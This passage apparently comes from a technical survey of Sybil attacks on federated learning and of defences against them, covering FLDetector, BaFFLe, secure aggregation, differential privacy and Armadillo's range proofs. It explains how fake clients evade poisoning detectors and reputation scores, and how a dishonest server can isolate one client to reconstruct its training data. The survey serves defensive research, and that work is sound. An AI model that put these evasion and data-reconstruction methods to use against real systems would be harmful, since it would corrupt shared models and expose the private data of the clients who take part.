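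| Sybils' share of clients | At least one Sybil tester: can halve an honest group's weight | At least two: can remove an honest group | All three: can clear a poisoned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% | 34% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

Zhao and colleagues' voting rule works well only if most testers are honest, although they say they do not restrict the number of malicious clients. Even if Sybils are a small minority of clients, they may be able to control the tests for a rare class. When clients hold different kinds of data, each one tells the server which classes it can test. The server cannot check this, so Sybils can volunteer for the class they want to attack. If only two honest clients have examples of that class, four Sybils would make up two thirds of the available testers.

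*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has clients test only the combined model, so the server does not need to see individual updates. In each round, a new random set of clients compares the model's errors in each class with those of recent versions. If too many of these clients reject the new model, the server keeps the old one. In tests on photographs and handwritten characters, BaFFLe detected up to 100% of backdoor attempts with a false alarm rate below 5%, even though no testing client had examples of the backdoor.

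BaFFLe also requires an honest majority in each round. Sybils that control the vote could approve a poisoned model, or stop training by rejecting every new version. More testers help only if most clients are honest. When 30% of clients are Sybils, increasing the number of testers from three to nine reduces the chance of a Sybil majority from 22% to 10%. When 70% are Sybils, the same increase raises the chance from 78% to 90%.

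### Searching for Sybils by their effect on the loss

Clients' reports can also help the server search for the source of a problem. In *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) studied a system in which clients add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy. In their attack, Sybils add far more noise than honest clients. The amount is set by a privacy budget, and a lower budget means more noise. Honest clients used a budget of 8 and Sybils used 0.3, so the Sybils' noise was about 27 times as large, other things being equal.

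The server watches the clients' average loss. If it falls too slowly, the server starts a binary search:

1. It divides the clients into two halves and averages the updates of each half.
2. It sends both resulting models to a random tenth of all clients, which report each model's loss on their own data.
3. It keeps searching in the half with the higher average loss until about 10% of the clients, or three clients, remain.
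4. It leaves the remaining suspects out of that round's average.

In a test on digits with 20 Sybils among 100 clients, accuracy fell from 97% to 10% under plain averaging, 15% under the trimmed mean and 86% under Krum. With the binary search, it stayed at 97%. This is surprising because the search removes at most about ten clients, leaving ten or more Sybils in the average. The paper does not explain why the remaining Sybils did so little harm.

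The tested attack changed only the noise in the Sybils' updates, but a Sybil can also lie about the loss. If the server picks ten of these 100 clients as testers, the chance that at least one is a Sybil is about 90%. That Sybil can report an enormous loss for whichever model performs better. Because the server averages the reports, a single false one can direct the search towards honest clients. Using the median instead would prevent this if fewer than half the testers were Sybils.

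### Predicting a client's next update

A client's own past gives the server evidence that does not depend on other clients' honesty. The server cannot repeat a client's training without its data, but it can predict roughly how the client's update should change as the shared model changes. *FLDetector* (2022) uses the formula

$$\hat g_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $g_{i,t-1}$ is the client's previous update and $w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the shared model. The matrix $H_t$ describes how updates respond to such changes. For a model with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries, so the server approximates its effect from recent models and combined updates.

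Suppose a model has one parameter and $H_t=-2$. If a client previously sent 0.8 and the parameter has since risen by 0.1, the server predicts an update of 0.6. If the client sends −0.5 instead, the mismatch is 1.1. One mismatch may be due to chance, so FLDetector adjusts each client's mismatches for their size across all clients, then averages them over ten rounds. If the averages form two distinct groups, it flags the clients in the higher group, removes them and restarts training.

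The method assumes that honest updates are predictable and malicious ones are not. This may be true of attackers that write their updates directly. But a Sybil that swaps the labels in its data and then trains normally is also predictable, because its updates respond to the shared model in much the same way as an honest client's. A more careful attacker could calculate the server's prediction from its own past updates and the shared models it receives, then stay close to that prediction while gradually steering the model towards its goal.

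Later tests showed problems even without such an attacker. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to differences between clients' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* finds that existing detection methods often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers plant a backdoor while others try to reduce overall accuracy.

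Khan and colleagues reviewed how researchers test defences, using FLDetector as one of three case studies. Of the 50 papers they surveyed, about 30% used only the MNIST digits, which are naturally hard to poison, and 40% used simple attacks.

### What the server has to remember

Methods that check an update against a client's past behaviour work only if the server can recognise the client when it returns. Methods that check updates against trusted data can work without a history for each client.

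| Method | What the server keeps between rounds | Must it recognise returning clients? |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | The root dataset | No |
| Zhao and colleagues' testing | Nothing about individual clients | No |
| BaFFLe | Recent shared models | No |
| Loss-based search | The starting loss and the latest average loss | No |
| FLDetector | Past models, and each client's last update and recent mismatches | Yes |
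| Reputation scores | One number per client | Yes |

Some methods need a much larger archive. *SecureAFL* (2026), designed for systems whose clients report at different times, keeps every shared model and every update. It predicts a client's current update from the last one that client sent, even if that was many rounds ago. *FedRecover* (2022) uses a similar archive to repair a model after the server has identified the attackers. It estimates many of the honest clients' updates instead of asking those clients to train again from the beginning.

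For a model with 10 million parameters stored at four bytes each, one update is 40 megabytes. Ten hospitals would send 400 gigabytes over 1,000 rounds, which a server can easily store. In a phone service with 5,000 devices per round, the devices would send 200 terabytes over the same number of rounds.

Even such a large archive would contain little about any one phone. If a service ran 10,000 rounds with 5,000 phones each, it would have 50 million places to fill, so each of a billion phones would take part 0.05 times on average. About 95% would never take part, and only about one in 800 would take part more than once. FLDetector needs an earlier update from a phone to make its prediction and ten rounds to compute its score, so it is useless here. It suits settings where every participant joins every round, such as a group of hospitals, and its original tests worked this way.

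### Reputation and new identities

A reputation score condenses a client's history into one number, which the server can use as the client's weight. One simple rule is

$$R_{i,t} = 0.9\,R_{i,t-1} + 0.1\,s_{i,t},$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the client's latest score, perhaps from FLTrust or from other clients' tests. Because the rule remembers good behaviour, an adversary can save up trust and then spend it. A client that starts at 0.5 and earns perfect scores for 30 rounds reaches 0.98. If it then attacks and scores 0 every time, its reputation stays above 0.5 for six more rounds. A rule that reacts faster would limit this damage but would also punish honest clients more for a single unusual update.

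The starting value is equally hard to choose. If newcomers start at 0.5, a Sybil whose reputation falls below that can return to 0.5 by registering again. If newcomers start at 0, Sybils gain nothing by rejoining, but an honest client needs seven perfect scores to reach 0.5. That takes seven rounds in a hospital federation, but most phones would never reach 0.5.

Rejoining under a new identity also defeats methods that need a longer history, including FoolsGold's comparison of summed updates. If FLDetector needs ten rounds to score a participant, an adversary can avoid being scored by replacing each Sybil's identity after nine. Keeping five Sybils active for 1,000 rounds this way takes about 560 registrations. A script could easily create them if the service accepts anyone, but a consortium of hospitals would notice that many new members.

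If the server cannot link a client's messages to one another, an adversary does not need to register again to escape its record. The server can still use FLTrust or ask clients to test a model, but it cannot build reputations or predict a client's next update from earlier ones. Pseudonyms that link a client's messages only within one context, such as a single training task, would give the server a limited history.

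FLDetector restarts training after it removes suspected clients, so an attacker could force repeated restarts by letting a few Sybils be caught and registering replacements each time. Each cycle would waste at least 50 rounds of honest clients' work, because FLDetector starts checking at round 50. A federation can prevent this by fixing its list of members before training starts, but it would then have to turn away honest latecomers.

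## What secure aggregation and added noise hide from the server

Most of the defences described so far require the server to see each client's update. Some federations hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. They may let the server learn only the sum of the updates, add random noise, or do both. These measures protect honest clients, but they also hide poisoned updates, and some fail if most clients in a round are fake.

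### What an update reveals

A phone's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*). For some neural networks, the server can even recover training examples exactly.

Suppose each neuron in a network's first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If only one training example $x$ activates a neuron, the gradient is $c\,x$ for the weights and $c$ for the bias, where $c$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the error. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives $x$. For example, if the weight gradients are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 and the bias gradient is 0.2, the training example was (3, 1, 2).

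Clients usually train on batches, and several examples may activate the same neuron, which mixes their contributions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to separate them. The server first recovers any example that is the only one to activate some neuron. It then calculates and subtracts that example's contribution to the other neurons. This can leave another neuron with only one example's contribution, so the server can repeat the process.

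In tests of the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a server that only observed an honestly trained model recovered 94–100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128, with their labels, from one update. A server that altered the model's first layer could recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred examples on many datasets.

The attack requires this type of first layer, which many image classifiers do not have, and an update computed in a single step from one batch, so it does not apply directly to federated averaging with several local steps. But other attacks work under different conditions, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists some that combine information from several rounds or recover text from language models.

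### How secure aggregation works

The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation gives it that sum without revealing the individual updates. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask that the server does not know. The client with the lower number adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If $x_u$ is client $u$'s update and $s_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with client $v$, it sends

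$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u}.$$

Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 7. Clients 1 and 2 share a mask of 5, clients 1 and 3 share −4, and clients 2 and 3 share 9.

| Client | Update | Masks applied | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +5 − 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −5 + 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | +4 − 9 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server sees 3, 7 and 2, which still sum to 12. These are the original numbers in a different order only because of the masks chosen for this example. In the real protocol, the masks are random numbers from a fixed range, and sums that exceed the range wrap around to its start. Each masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so the server learns nothing from it alone.

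Real updates are long vectors, so exchanging a full-length mask with every other client would take too much bandwidth. Instead, each pair of clients exchanges public keys through the server to agree on a short secret seed, which both clients expand into the same mask.

If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. For example, if client 3 drops out before sending its value, the server has 3 + 7 = 10, but the remaining updates sum to 5. To allow recovery, each client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. Any $t$ shares are enough to reconstruct the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes a version for three clients in which any two shares suffice. Clients 1 and 2 send the server their shares of client 3's key, and the server uses the key to recompute the masks −4 and 9. These add 5 to the total, so the server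 subtracts 5 to get the correct sum.

This repair would expose client 3 if it were slow rather than gone. When its masked value of 2 arrived late, the server could remove the masks and recover its actual value, 2 − 4 + 9 = 7. Each client therefore adds another mask of its own and gives the other clients shares of that mask's seed too. If client 3's own mask is 6, it sends 8 instead of 2, and the server can recover only 8 − 4 + 9 = 13. For each client, the others help the server remove either its own mask, if it stayed, or its shared masks, if it dropped out, but never both.

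A dishonest server might tell some clients that client 3 had stayed and others that it had dropped out, to collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the clients sign and compare lists of who is still taking part, and the operator sets the threshold $t$ high enough. With 100 clients, $t = 67$ protects against a server that colludes with up to 33 of them. The sum then always includes at least 34 clients that are not colluding with the server.

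The protocol is practical for large groups. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit values per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. Dropouts mostly slow down the server. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 values per update, the server's computing time rose from 2 seconds to 143 seconds when 30% of the clients dropped out. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) later reduced the overhead in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*.

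### Defences that lose their input

Secure aggregation rules out every defence that requires the server to examine individual updates. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold cannot be used with it, and the same is true of most of the other methods.

| What the server must see | Defences | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Each update | Median, trimmed mean, Krum, norm bounding, FoolsGold, FLAME, AlignIns, EnCAgg, CRAFT, FLTrust, FLDetector | Unusable in their normal form |
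| The average of each small group | Bucketing, testing of group models by other clients | Possible if each group runs the protocol separately |
| Only the combined model | BaFFLe | Still usable |

An attacker can also send an update of any size. If client 3 replaces its 7 with 700, the server gets a sum of 705 but cannot tell which client caused the problem. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest repeating the round with different clients if the total is obviously wrong, but acknowledge that the server might not notice a client that only doubles its values. They considered requiring proof that each update is within the permitted range, but with 2017 techniques, one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol. Newer proofs about masked updates are intended to solve this problem. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may lack the test data needed to recognise a poisoned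 model.

Running the protocol separately in small groups is a compromise. As with bucketing, the server sees one average per group and can apply a robust rule such as the median. Larger groups hide each client better, but they are also more likely to contain a Sybil, which can corrupt the whole group's average. If a share $p$ of clients are Sybils and the server forms groups of $k$ at random, the chance that a group has none is about $(1-p)^k$. The median needs more than half of the groups to be free of Sybils, which limits the group size:

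| Sybils' share of clients | Largest group size |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 30% | 1 |

With 30% Sybils, even groups of two are too large, so the server would have to see each update individually. These limits are slightly optimistic, because an unlucky grouping can spread the Sybils across more groups than expected.

### Where the noise is added

Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum itself reveals. If only one client has ever typed a certain name, the combined model may still learn it. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $R$,

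$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in R] + \delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, one record can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If $\varepsilon = 1$, one record can nearly triple that probability. The guarantee is stronger if the datasets being compared differ in one client's entire data instead of one record.

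The size of each update must be limited before noise is added, because no fixed amount of noise can hide an update of unlimited size. With central noise, the server limits the size of each update and adds noise once to the total. With client-side noise, also called local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before sending its update.

Distributed noise is a compromise between the two. Each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum of the updates, which contains enough noise to protect everyone. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each of $M$ clients adds noise with $1/(M-1)$ of the variance it would need on its own.

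The table compares the methods for 100 clients, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise needed to hide one client's contribution.

| Method | Noise in each update | Noise in the average | Whom a client must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | $0.01s$ | The server |
| Client-side | $s$ | $0.1s$ | Nobody else |
| Distributed | $0.1s$ | $0.01s$ | Enough of the other clients |

With 100 clients, adding noise on each client makes the average ten times as noisy as adding the same amount once to the sum, because the independent noise terms only partly cancel. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of clients.

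### Why client-side noise makes manipulation easier

Sybils do not have to add the noise that honest clients add. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that leaving it out gives them much more influence than lying about their data would.

In a simple survey example, each client holds either +1 or −1. It reports its true value with probability $(1+a)/2$ and the opposite value otherwise. If $a=0.1$, it reports the truth 55% of the time, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. The randomisation shrinks the average report to a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies it by ten. This correction also multiplies the influence of any client that skips the randomisation.

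Suppose 50 of 1,000 clients are Sybils and the honest clients' values average 0. If the Sybils pretend to hold +1 but randomise their reports as instructed, they raise the estimate by 0.05 on average. If they always report +1, they raise it by $50/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.5$ on average. With 100 Sybils always reporting +1, the expected estimate would be 1, the same as if every client held +1.

Cheu and colleagues prove that any protocol of this kind has a similar weakness if each client sends its message without further exchanges with the server. The breakdown point is on the order of $\varepsilon$ for averages of gradients, but it can be much lower when the server estimates how often people use each word in a vocabulary of $d$ words. There, Sybils can do about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ times as much damage by writing their messages directly as by lying about their words. With 10,000 words and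 $\varepsilon = 1$, they can do 100 times as much damage, and roughly 1% of clients could make the estimate useless, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These proofs do not cover a full training run, in which clients respond to a model that changes each round, but the same problem can arise within a single round. Suppose honest clients limit their updates to length 1 and then add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of a million parameters. The noise alone has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$, so the server has to accept updates of that length. A Sybil can then send a vector of length 1,000 that points entirely in its chosen direction. In an average over 1,000 clients, this vector moves the model by 1 in that direction, as much as all the honest clients could if their updates all pointed the same way.

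The server could in principle recognise Sybils that all send the same vector, but the Sybils can add some noise of their own. The noise in everyone's updates also makes comparisons harder, and Jiang and colleagues point out that defences that look for suspicious updates are less able to detect Sybils as a result. Cheu and colleagues suggest using software attestation to check that clients randomise correctly, or cryptography that gives clients the benefits of central noise without a trusted server.

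### How central noise can blunt poisoning

When a trusted server adds the noise, the Sybils cannot leave it out. The server also caps the size of every update, so each Sybil can change the total only slightly, and the noise may hide that change. FLAME uses a cap and server-side noise to weaken backdoors that its clustering step misses.

The definition of differential privacy limits the damage. Suppose the guarantee covers each client's entire contribution over the whole training run, and $\delta$ is negligible. Adding one Sybil can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, and adding $k$ Sybils by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If training without Sybils had a 0.1% chance of producing a certain harmful model, the upper limits would be:

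| Sybils | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 14.8% | No limit |

The guarantee is useful against a few Sybils but soon disappears as their number grows. An attack may still fail where the guarantee no longer holds, because the table shows only what the definition rules out. The protection also disadvantages honest clients with rare data, such as the only children's hospital taking part, because noise that hides one Sybil's influence also hides what the model could learn from them.

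When central noise is combined with secure aggregation, the server can no longer cap individual updates because it does not see them. It can ask clients to cap their own updates, but a Sybil can ignore the request. The noise still protects the privacy of honest clients that obey the cap, but it no longer limits poisoning unless each client proves that its update is small enough.

### The cost of combining privacy and robustness

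*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), notes that earlier work found that privacy and robustness help each other when only the published model needs protection. The paper proves that they conflict when clients do not trust the server with their updates and must also hide their data from it.

Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, each client has $m$ examples, the model has $d$ parameters, and $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error must be at least

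$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right).$$

| Part of the error | Cause |
|---|---|
| $d/(\varepsilon^2 n m^2)$ | Privacy noise, even without attackers |
| $f/(n\,\varepsilon^2 m^2)$ | Privacy noise and attackers together |
| $f\,G^2/n$ | Attackers and differences between clients, even without noise |

The combined error has the same form as the error from heterogeneous data, with $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$ in place of $G^2$. Like heterogeneous data, noise makes honest updates differ, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both errors that involve noise. Adding clients reduces the error from privacy alone, but not the other two errors if the malicious share stays the same.

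If the server uses a suitable aggregation rule, combining privacy with protection against attackers adds only $f/d$ times the error caused by privacy alone, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $d$ is the number of model parameters. Ten attackers therefore add very little error when the model has a million parameters. With the median, the known guarantee is worse by a factor of $d$, so the added error can be $f$ times the error caused by privacy alone.

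The paper's own rule achieves the better result by searching for the group of $n-f$ updates that vary least in any direction, then averaging them. The search is feasible with ten hospitals and three attackers, which give 120 possible groups, but 100 clients and ten attackers give about 17 trillion.

These results assume that the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about clients' data, that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and that the privacy guarantee covers individual records. The proof of the minimum error uses a simple averaging problem. Proving all three error terms together also requires very strong privacy, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each, while the proof of the combined term alone allows any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The matching guarantee for the paper's algorithm applies when the loss has a single minimum and gradients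 are bounded, which is not generally true of neural networks.

A later method reduces the conflict by letting most of the noise cancel. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) have each pair of clients share a secret seed, as in secure aggregation. One client adds noise generated from the seed and the other subtracts it. Each individual update is still about as noisy as with client-side noise, which makes malicious updates harder to spot. The paper therefore introduces an aggregation rule that repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those far from the average in that direction.

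For a guarantee that covers each client's entire data, the error due to noise is of order $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, compared with $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for central noise and $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ for client-side noise. Ignoring constants, with 100 clients, five of them malicious, the error is six times that of central noise, compared with 100 times for client-side noise. The advantage over client-side noise disappears as the Sybils approach a fixed share of the federation, and the server needs an upper limit on their number.

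In tests with five malicious clients among 100, accuracy was 83% on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing. These results matched training with central noise and no attackers, while training with client-side noise reached only about 30%. When the malicious clients gave the server their seeds, accuracy on digits fell by 8 percentage points because honest clients needed more noise to stay equally private.

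However, the privacy guarantees in these tests were very weak. The value of $\varepsilon$ was 27.8 for digits and 39.6 for clothing, and $e^{27.8}$ is about a trillion. The tests also used small models and gave honest clients similar data, so they do not show that the method works with strong privacy or with clients whose data differ widely.

### When the server creates the fake clients

A dishonest server can use Sybils to defeat secure aggregation. In the example with three clients, suppose the server controls clients 2 and 3 and has each contribute 0. The sum is then 2, which is client 1's update. The cryptography works correctly, but it hides client 1's update only among updates that the server already knows.

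Boenisch and colleagues used this idea to attack a system with both secure aggregation and distributed noise. The server selects one real client and fills the rest of the round with Sybils that send zeros and add no noise. The real client adds only its small share of the noise, so the total in a round of 100 clients has about a tenth of the intended amount.

The server also changes the model's first layer so that fewer examples activate each neuron, which makes the examples easier to separate. The same example may then appear at up to 70 of 1,000 neurons, giving the server many noisy copies of it. Averaging 70 equally noisy copies would reduce the noise by a factor of about eight. The researchers recovered recognisable pictures and text this way.

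They also measured how much other honest clients help. Each round had 50 clients with 20 pictures each, and the server replaced some of the clients with Sybils.

| Honest clients, including the target | Target's pictures the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

These figures overstate how much the server learned, because a separated picture could still be too noisy to recognise. But they show that a few honest clients offer little protection against this attack.

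The server's operator needs far fewer Sybils than an outside attacker because the server chooses who takes part. To isolate one phone in a round of 5,000, the operator needs only 4,999 Sybils and can reuse them for the next target. Boenisch and colleagues report that Google researchers added 189 Sybil devices to Gboard's training system for a research project. They suggest that a few employees could carry out the attack without their company's approval, and that it would be hard to notice if it ran in only a few rounds.

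Bonawitz and colleagues anticipated part of this danger, and their protocol requires a registry of public keys when the server may be dishonest. Without it, the server could simulate every other client. The registry lets a client check that messages come from registered participants, but it does not prove that they are independent, so a server that can register 4,999 devices of its own can still make them the only other participants alongside a real client.

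Clients could protect themselves by adding the full amount of noise locally, but this would make the model less accurate and easier for Sybils to manipulate. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people who do not trust the server should either accept these drawbacks or stay out. They also discuss verifying users, decentralising control and using specialised hardware.

Blocking fake clients (Sybils) protects real clients' privacy as well as the model. However, an operator that checks identities itself can block outsiders' Sybils and still admit its own. To protect clients from the operator, an independent party must verify the participants, and the server must not be free to choose which of them train together.

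## Checking hidden updates with cryptography

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot limit their size. A single fake client (Sybil) could then ruin the model with one enormous update. To restore the limit, each client can prove cryptographically that its hidden update is small enough, and the server adds up only the updates whose proofs pass. Some newer protocols also filter hidden updates by their direction, or let outsiders check that the server applied its filter correctly. But these proofs don't verify who is behind an update, so every Sybil can produce one.

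### Proving that a hidden update is small

The proofs start from a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a client's choice without revealing it, and the client cannot change the contents later. In a Pedersen commitment, a common type, the client hides a number $v$ by picking a random number $r$ and publishing

$$C(v,r) = G^v H^r .$$

$G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which recovering an exponent is infeasible, and nobody knows which power of $G$ gives $H$. The client opens the commitment by revealing $v$ and $r$. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so other parties can add numbers they cannot see.

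A range proof convinces a verifier that a committed number lies within certain limits. It is usually a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else about the number. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, base theirs on the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. If $B$ is the greatest length allowed for an update $x$, the client finds four whole numbers that satisfy

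$$B^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 .$$

The client commits to four integers and proves that their squares add up to the squared limit minus the update's squared length. Suppose the limit is 10, so its square is 100, and the update is (3, −5, 4), whose squared length is 50. The remaining 50 equals $7^2 + 1^2 + 0^2 + 0^2$, so the client can complete the proof. If the update were (9, −5, 4), its squared length would be 122, and the remainder would be −22, which no sum of squares can equal. The cryptography uses numbers that wrap around at a very large value $q$, which a cheater could exploit to make a false equation appear true. The client therefore also proves that all the numbers are too small to wrap around.

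Limiting each value separately requires one such equation per value, and an update has thousands of values. To save work, the client proves a single weighted sum of the equations, with weights 1, $r$, $r^2$ and so on. The client cannot choose $r$, because it is a random challenge calculated from the commitments. If even one of $\ell$ equations is false, the combined equation holds with probability at most about $\ell/q$. In Armadillo, $q$ is about $2^{253}$, so this probability is negligible.

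Most systems of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The server announces the limits. Each client trains as usual and rounds its update to whole numbers.
2. The client commits to the update.
3. It proves that the committed update is within the limits.
4. It masks or encrypts the update, sends it, and proves that it matches the commitment. Otherwise, a client could prove that one update is small and send another.
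5. The server drops every client whose proof fails. It then recovers the sum of the remaining updates, usually with help from some of the clients.

### From Prio to ACORN

Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, splits each client's data among two or more servers. The servers jointly check that the data are valid without any single server seeing them. Clients have to trust that at least one server will not collude with the others. Ma and colleagues consider this unrealistic in federated learning because one organisation usually runs the whole service.

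Later systems need only one server. In EIFFeL, from 2022, each client divides its update among all the others, who check it together. This allows almost any kind of check, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. RoFL instead adds range proofs to the masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues. This takes much less work, but the server has to abandon the round if it detects certain kinds of cheating.

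ACORN (2023) has two versions. ACORN-detect has shorter proofs than RoFL but, like RoFL, stops the round when it finds a cheater. ACORN-robust identifies cheaters and removes their contributions, but this takes several more exchanges between the server and the clients. A Sybil that only wants to block training succeeds if the round stops, so a useful system has to finish the round without the cheaters.

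### How Armadillo works

Armadillo removes cheaters in three rounds of communication, however many clients take part. Each client encrypts its update with its own random key, using a type of encryption in which the sum of the encrypted updates can be decrypted with the sum of the keys. In a simplified example, three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 7 and keys of 10, 20 and 30. They send 12, 23 and 37, which add up to 72. Given the sum of the keys, 60, the server can subtract it from 72 to get the sum of the updates, 12, but it cannot compute any single update.

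The real keys have 256 numbers each, while the updates in the tests had up to about 16,000, so adding up the keys takes much less work than adding up the updates. Each client splits its key into shares and sends one to each member of a randomly chosen committee of clients, called the decryptors. Each decryptor adds up the shares it receives, and the server combines these totals into the sum of the keys.

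A client has to prove that its update is within two limits, one on each value and one on the length of the whole vector. In the tests, every value had to be a whole number from −6 to 6, and the length could be at most 512. An update with 7,281 or fewer values can't exceed that length even if every value is 6, so the length limit matters only for larger updates. An operator would have to choose both limits to suit its own model.

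The client also proves that it encrypted the update and split its key correctly. Malicious clients can still try to disrupt the calculation by sending bad shares. Suppose client 3 sends a valid share to decryptor 1 and an invalid one to decryptor 2. Decryptor 1 then adds up the shares of all three clients, while decryptor 2 leaves out client 3. Because their totals cover different sets of clients, the server cannot recover any sum.

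To solve this, a decryptor that receives a bad share sends the server a complaint, which reveals the share and proves that the decryptor decrypted it correctly. The server already has the encrypted share and the client's commitment to the correct one, so it can check the complaint. If the complaint is justified, the server tells all decryptors to leave that client out. A malicious decryptor cannot use a false complaint to exclude an honest client, because the complaint would fail the check. If a malicious decryptor reports a wrong total, the server can correct it as long as there are not too many errors.

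Complaints could expose honest clients. A Sybil working with the server might copy an honest client's encrypted share and submit it as its own, hoping that a decryptor would reject the share and reveal its contents. Each encrypted share therefore carries a label naming its sender, recipient and round. The decryptor can report a copy with the wrong label as invalid without decrypting it.

### How many Sybils Armadillo can tolerate

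The server can exclude any number of clients with invalid proofs, but the committee has a breakdown point of its own. Let $c$ be the number of decryptors, $\eta$ the share that are malicious and $\delta$ the share that drop out. With keys of 256 numbers, the guarantees require roughly

$$c\,(1 - \delta - 3\eta) > 255 .$$

Armadillo's standard committee has 512 decryptors. If 5% drop out, it can tolerate about 75 malicious ones, or 15%. A larger committee can tolerate a higher share, but always less than a third. The committee is a random sample of the clients, so the Sybils' share of the decryptors should be close to their share of all clients. If Sybils make up 40% of the federation, no practical committee size will restore the guarantees. They could stop the server from recovering the sum, and Armadillo would no longer guarantee honest clients' privacy against a server that colludes with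 the Sybils.

Even with few Sybils, the privacy guarantee holds only if the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server could forward an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. The decryptor would then complain and reveal what it needed to keep secret. Ma and colleagues note that RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy against a dishonest server, but that nobody has published a formal proof of this privacy when clients must prove limits on their updates.

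### What Armadillo costs

Ma and colleagues measured these costs on an Apple M4 processor, using one thread for the client and eight for the server:

| | About 1,000 values | About 16,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Client's computing time | 1.1 s | 15 s |
| Data each client sends | 166 KB | 660 KB |
| Server's time per additional client | 3 ms | 15 ms |

For the longer updates, proving the two limits takes about 8 of the 15 seconds. Most of the rest is spent proving that the client encrypted its update correctly. Without protection, the same update would take 32 KB at 16 bits per value, so the client sends about 20 times as much data to protect it.

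Armadillo's main advantage over ACORN-robust is that it spends less time waiting for slow clients. In a simulation with 1,000 clients, each protocol could lose at most 10% of them in total. Armadillo could therefore lose about 3.3% in each of its three rounds, and it waited 12 seconds per round. ACORN-robust needed 9 to 13 rounds and could lose only about 1% in each, so it had to wait 22.5 to 25.5 seconds per round. A complete aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. The figures for ACORN-robust are estimates that Ma and colleagues based on timings of its individual operations, because its designers never implemented it.

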